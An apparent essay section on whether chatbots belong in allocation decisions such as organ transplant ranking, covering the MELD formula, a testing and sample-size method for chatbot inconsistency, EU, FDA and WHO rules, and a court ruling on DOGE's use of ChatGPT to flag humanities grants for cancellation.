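A formula gives the same result every time, and anyone can recalculate it. From 2002 the US ranked most patients waiting for a liver by the MELD score, which estimates the risk of dying within three months from three blood tests:

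$$\text{MELD} = 9.57\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 11.2\ln(\text{INR}) + 6.43$$

Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises as the liver fails, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with a creatinine of 2, a bilirubin of 3 and an INR of 1.5 has a MELD score of 21.8, which rounds to 22. The score doesn't depend on the hospital, the day or the order in which a clerk lists the patients.

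The formula was consistent, but it was also unfair to women. Muscles produce creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so they tended to score lower than men with equally poor kidneys. The version that the US adopted in 2023 gives women extra points. This change took two decades, but researchers could see which term caused the problem and how many points would correct it, whereas nobody can identify the corresponding term in a chatbot.

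People can cheat formulas too. In a scandal that broke in 2012, investigators found that doctors at German hospitals had falsified records to move their patients up the liver transplant list, in some cases by reporting dialysis that never took place. The MELD score treats patients on dialysis as having a creatinine of 4, so a false report of dialysis would add 6.6 points to the score of the patient above. But an auditor can check such a report against the hospital's records and a court can punish the lie, whereas nobody could prosecute an applicant for writing "disadvantaged" to influence a chatbot.

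Somebody still has to choose the weights. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm decides who gets which kidney. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, describe the usual weights as ad hoc and set by a committee. They asked members of the public which facts about patients should count, had them choose between pairs of patients, and calculated weights from the answers. In simulations, the exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked the types of patient in the same order. This is useful because people can debate an order of priority more easily than exact numbers.

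A chatbot's verdict adds little where a formula already exists. Even when Murray and colleagues gave GPT-4o the rule for a suitable kidney match, it made mistakes that a few lines of ordinary code would never make. A more promising use of the model is to read doctors' notes or an applicant's letter and fill in the fields the formula needs. These fields have right answers, so a clerk can check them against the documents. Cases that depend on information outside the fields are harder. For example, US transplant doctors can apply for extra priority when the standard score understates a patient's risk, and panels of specialists review those requests. A chatbot's inconsistency would be hardest to rule out in these reviews, where using one would also be tempting.

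### A test before use

An office that still wants a chatbot's verdicts should first keep everything that affects them unchanged: the model version, the prompt, the settings, the filters and the code that reads the answers. GPT-4o's answers to the lever question shifted within nine days under the same version name, so specifying a version isn't enough. It is safest to run a downloadable model on the office's own computers, where engineers can also remove variation caused by server load.

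The test cases should come from the office's own files, with names removed, and many should fall near the cutoff for a place. Invented patients can hide inconsistency. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a simulated patient, most of the inconsistency disappeared.

People who haven't seen the model's answers should then write the variations, and others should confirm that the relevant facts survived. Each case needs five comparisons:

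| What the tester changes | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Stay the same |
| The wording | Stay the same |
| The positions and labels | Follow the person, not the position |
| A detail the criteria exclude | Stay the same |
| A fact the criteria make decisive | Change in the direction the criteria require |

The first row sets the noise level for the others, and the last catches a model that always gives the same answer.

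Caseworkers or doctors should judge the same cases from the same information twice, several weeks apart. The office should publish its limits on inconsistency before anyone sees the results. These limits can differ by type of case. A reversed ranking of two nearly equal patients is tolerable if the office has already decided to settle such cases by lot, but a reversed ranking of a patient in cardiac arrest and one with a sprained ankle is not.

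After that, the office could run the model alongside its normal process for a few months without acting on its verdicts. It should also compare how often each group wins and look for mistakes that never vary, because the five comparisons don't measure validity. A model that ranked every smoker last, contrary to the criteria, could pass the first three rows, and the fourth would reveal the error only if the testers varied smoking.

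### How many cases

Suppose a tester finds no flips in $n$ independent cases. The highest flip rate $r$ still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 30 cases, $r$ is 9.5%, and with 300 it is just under 1%. Getting $r$ below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. In an office that decides 10,000 cases a year, a flip rate of 1% means about 100 people whose result could have gone the other way.

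The cases must really be independent. Asking about ten households in 30 wordings each gives 300 answers, but they are worth far less than 300 cases, because a model that is steady on one wording of a case will probably be steady on the next. If each case has $m$ answers and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the effective number of cases is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

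where $n$ is the total number of answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers count as about 19 cases, and finding no flips among them would only put the rate below about 14%.

The mix of cases matters as much as the number. If only 30 of the 300 are near-ties, where flips are most likely, the test cannot rule out a flip rate of almost 10% among them. An office that cares about near-ties, or about a particular group of applicants, needs 300 cases of each kind.

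A test that allows no flips can also reject a good model. With 300 cases, a model with a true flip rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time by chance. A 475-case test that allows one flip gives the same 95% assurance that the rate is below 1%, and the same model would pass it 92% of the time.

Any change to the model, prompt or software requires a new test. Between tests, the office can resubmit a fixed set of cases every day to catch unannounced changes. If it uses 60 cases that normally get the same verdict every time, it has a 95% chance of noticing an update that changes one verdict in 20.

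### Laws and guidance

The EU's AI Act classes two kinds of allocation system as high-risk: software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, and software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Both fall under the Act's category of access to essential services, for which the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

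Once the duties apply, providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and ensure that the systems remain consistently accurate throughout their lifetime. An organisation that uses a general-purpose chatbot for one of these purposes can become a provider itself and take on the same duties. The Act sets no maximum flip rate, so a regulator or standards body would have to decide what "consistently" means for a housing list.

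In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. A 2016 law, which the FDA interprets in its guidance on clinical decision support, exempts software that meets several conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and so needn't rely primarily on them. A chatbot will supply reasons on request, but they may not be what produced its verdict, so it is doubtful that reading them counts as reviewing the basis. The condition also concerns advice about a patient's care and doesn't address whether two competing patients are treated equally. Housing is outside the FDA's remit.

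World Health Organization guidance on large generative models, published in January 2024, recommends that governments require independent audits of widely used models, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. The guidance isn't binding, and such audits would miss arbitrary answers if they were equally common in every group.

Some doctors would go further and allow chatbots in triage and end-of-life decisions only in supervised research or controlled pilots. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) puts these decisions in the highest of three risk tiers, based on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much a clinician must contribute to using the answer safely. The tiers reflect the judgment of six specialists who searched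 the literature up to January 2025, so the evidence doesn't cover newer and better models. Reversibility would still matter with a better model, because a surgeon can't take back a transplanted kidney if a second run favours another patient.

### Plans and actual use

Murray and colleagues cite the Duke Institute for Health Innovation as working on language models for organ allocation. The institute proposes using them only to support a surgeon's decision to accept or decline a kidney offered for a patient, not to rank the waiting list. The US system already decides which patient is next for a kidney and offers it to that patient's transplant centre.

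One of its reasons is that surgeons disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. The test therefore needs to compare the model with surgeons, because a model that changed its decisions as often as they do would leave the problem unsolved. The decision whether to accept a kidney also affects other patients, because a kidney that one centre declines goes to the next person on the list.

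A separate line of work at Duke tries to build people's moral judgments into allocation software. It produced Freedman and colleagues' exchange weights, which feed an ordinary algorithm, not a chatbot. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, proposes combining stated moral rules with what a computer learns from people's choices, to avoid errors caused by ignorance, confusion or bias. In The Outline's *Should AI Decide Who Gets a Kidney*, John Dickerson, who helped develop the exchange algorithm, said that the team wasn't calling for the public to take over organ allocation. People interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) were both enthusiastic and worried about AI assisting with such decisions.

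US officials have already used ChatGPT to help decide who would lose public money. The court ruling *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to describe how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities in April 2025. The endowment's staff had rated each grant for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related topics. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, pasted the short descriptions of grants they had marked "not applicable" into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters.

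Fox didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, on the grounds that the digitisation project promoted inclusivity in digitisation. The endowment's acting chairman, whose name went on the cancellation letters, testified that he hadn't known about ChatGPT and didn't think AI was suitable for the job. He asked DOGE to spare grants with no real DEI component, but it refused. Its cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

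The ruling doesn't say whether any question was asked more than once, so we can't calculate a flip rate from it. McMahon suspects that the wording of the requests led ChatGPT to the answer Fox wanted. That is plausible, since the words "at all" encourage a yes, but nobody seems to have tested it by asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI. More consistent answers would not have fixed the process. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and a keyword search gives the same result every time.

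McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 (date from Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million*, 2026) that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" (quoted in WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026).

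The people who lost their grants could not have learned any of this from the cancellation letters. The version that McMahon quotes gives three reasons: the agency's new priorities, the President's agenda and an unexplained failure to comply with the grant's terms. It mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. The prompt and ChatGPT's answers became known only after the court ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.
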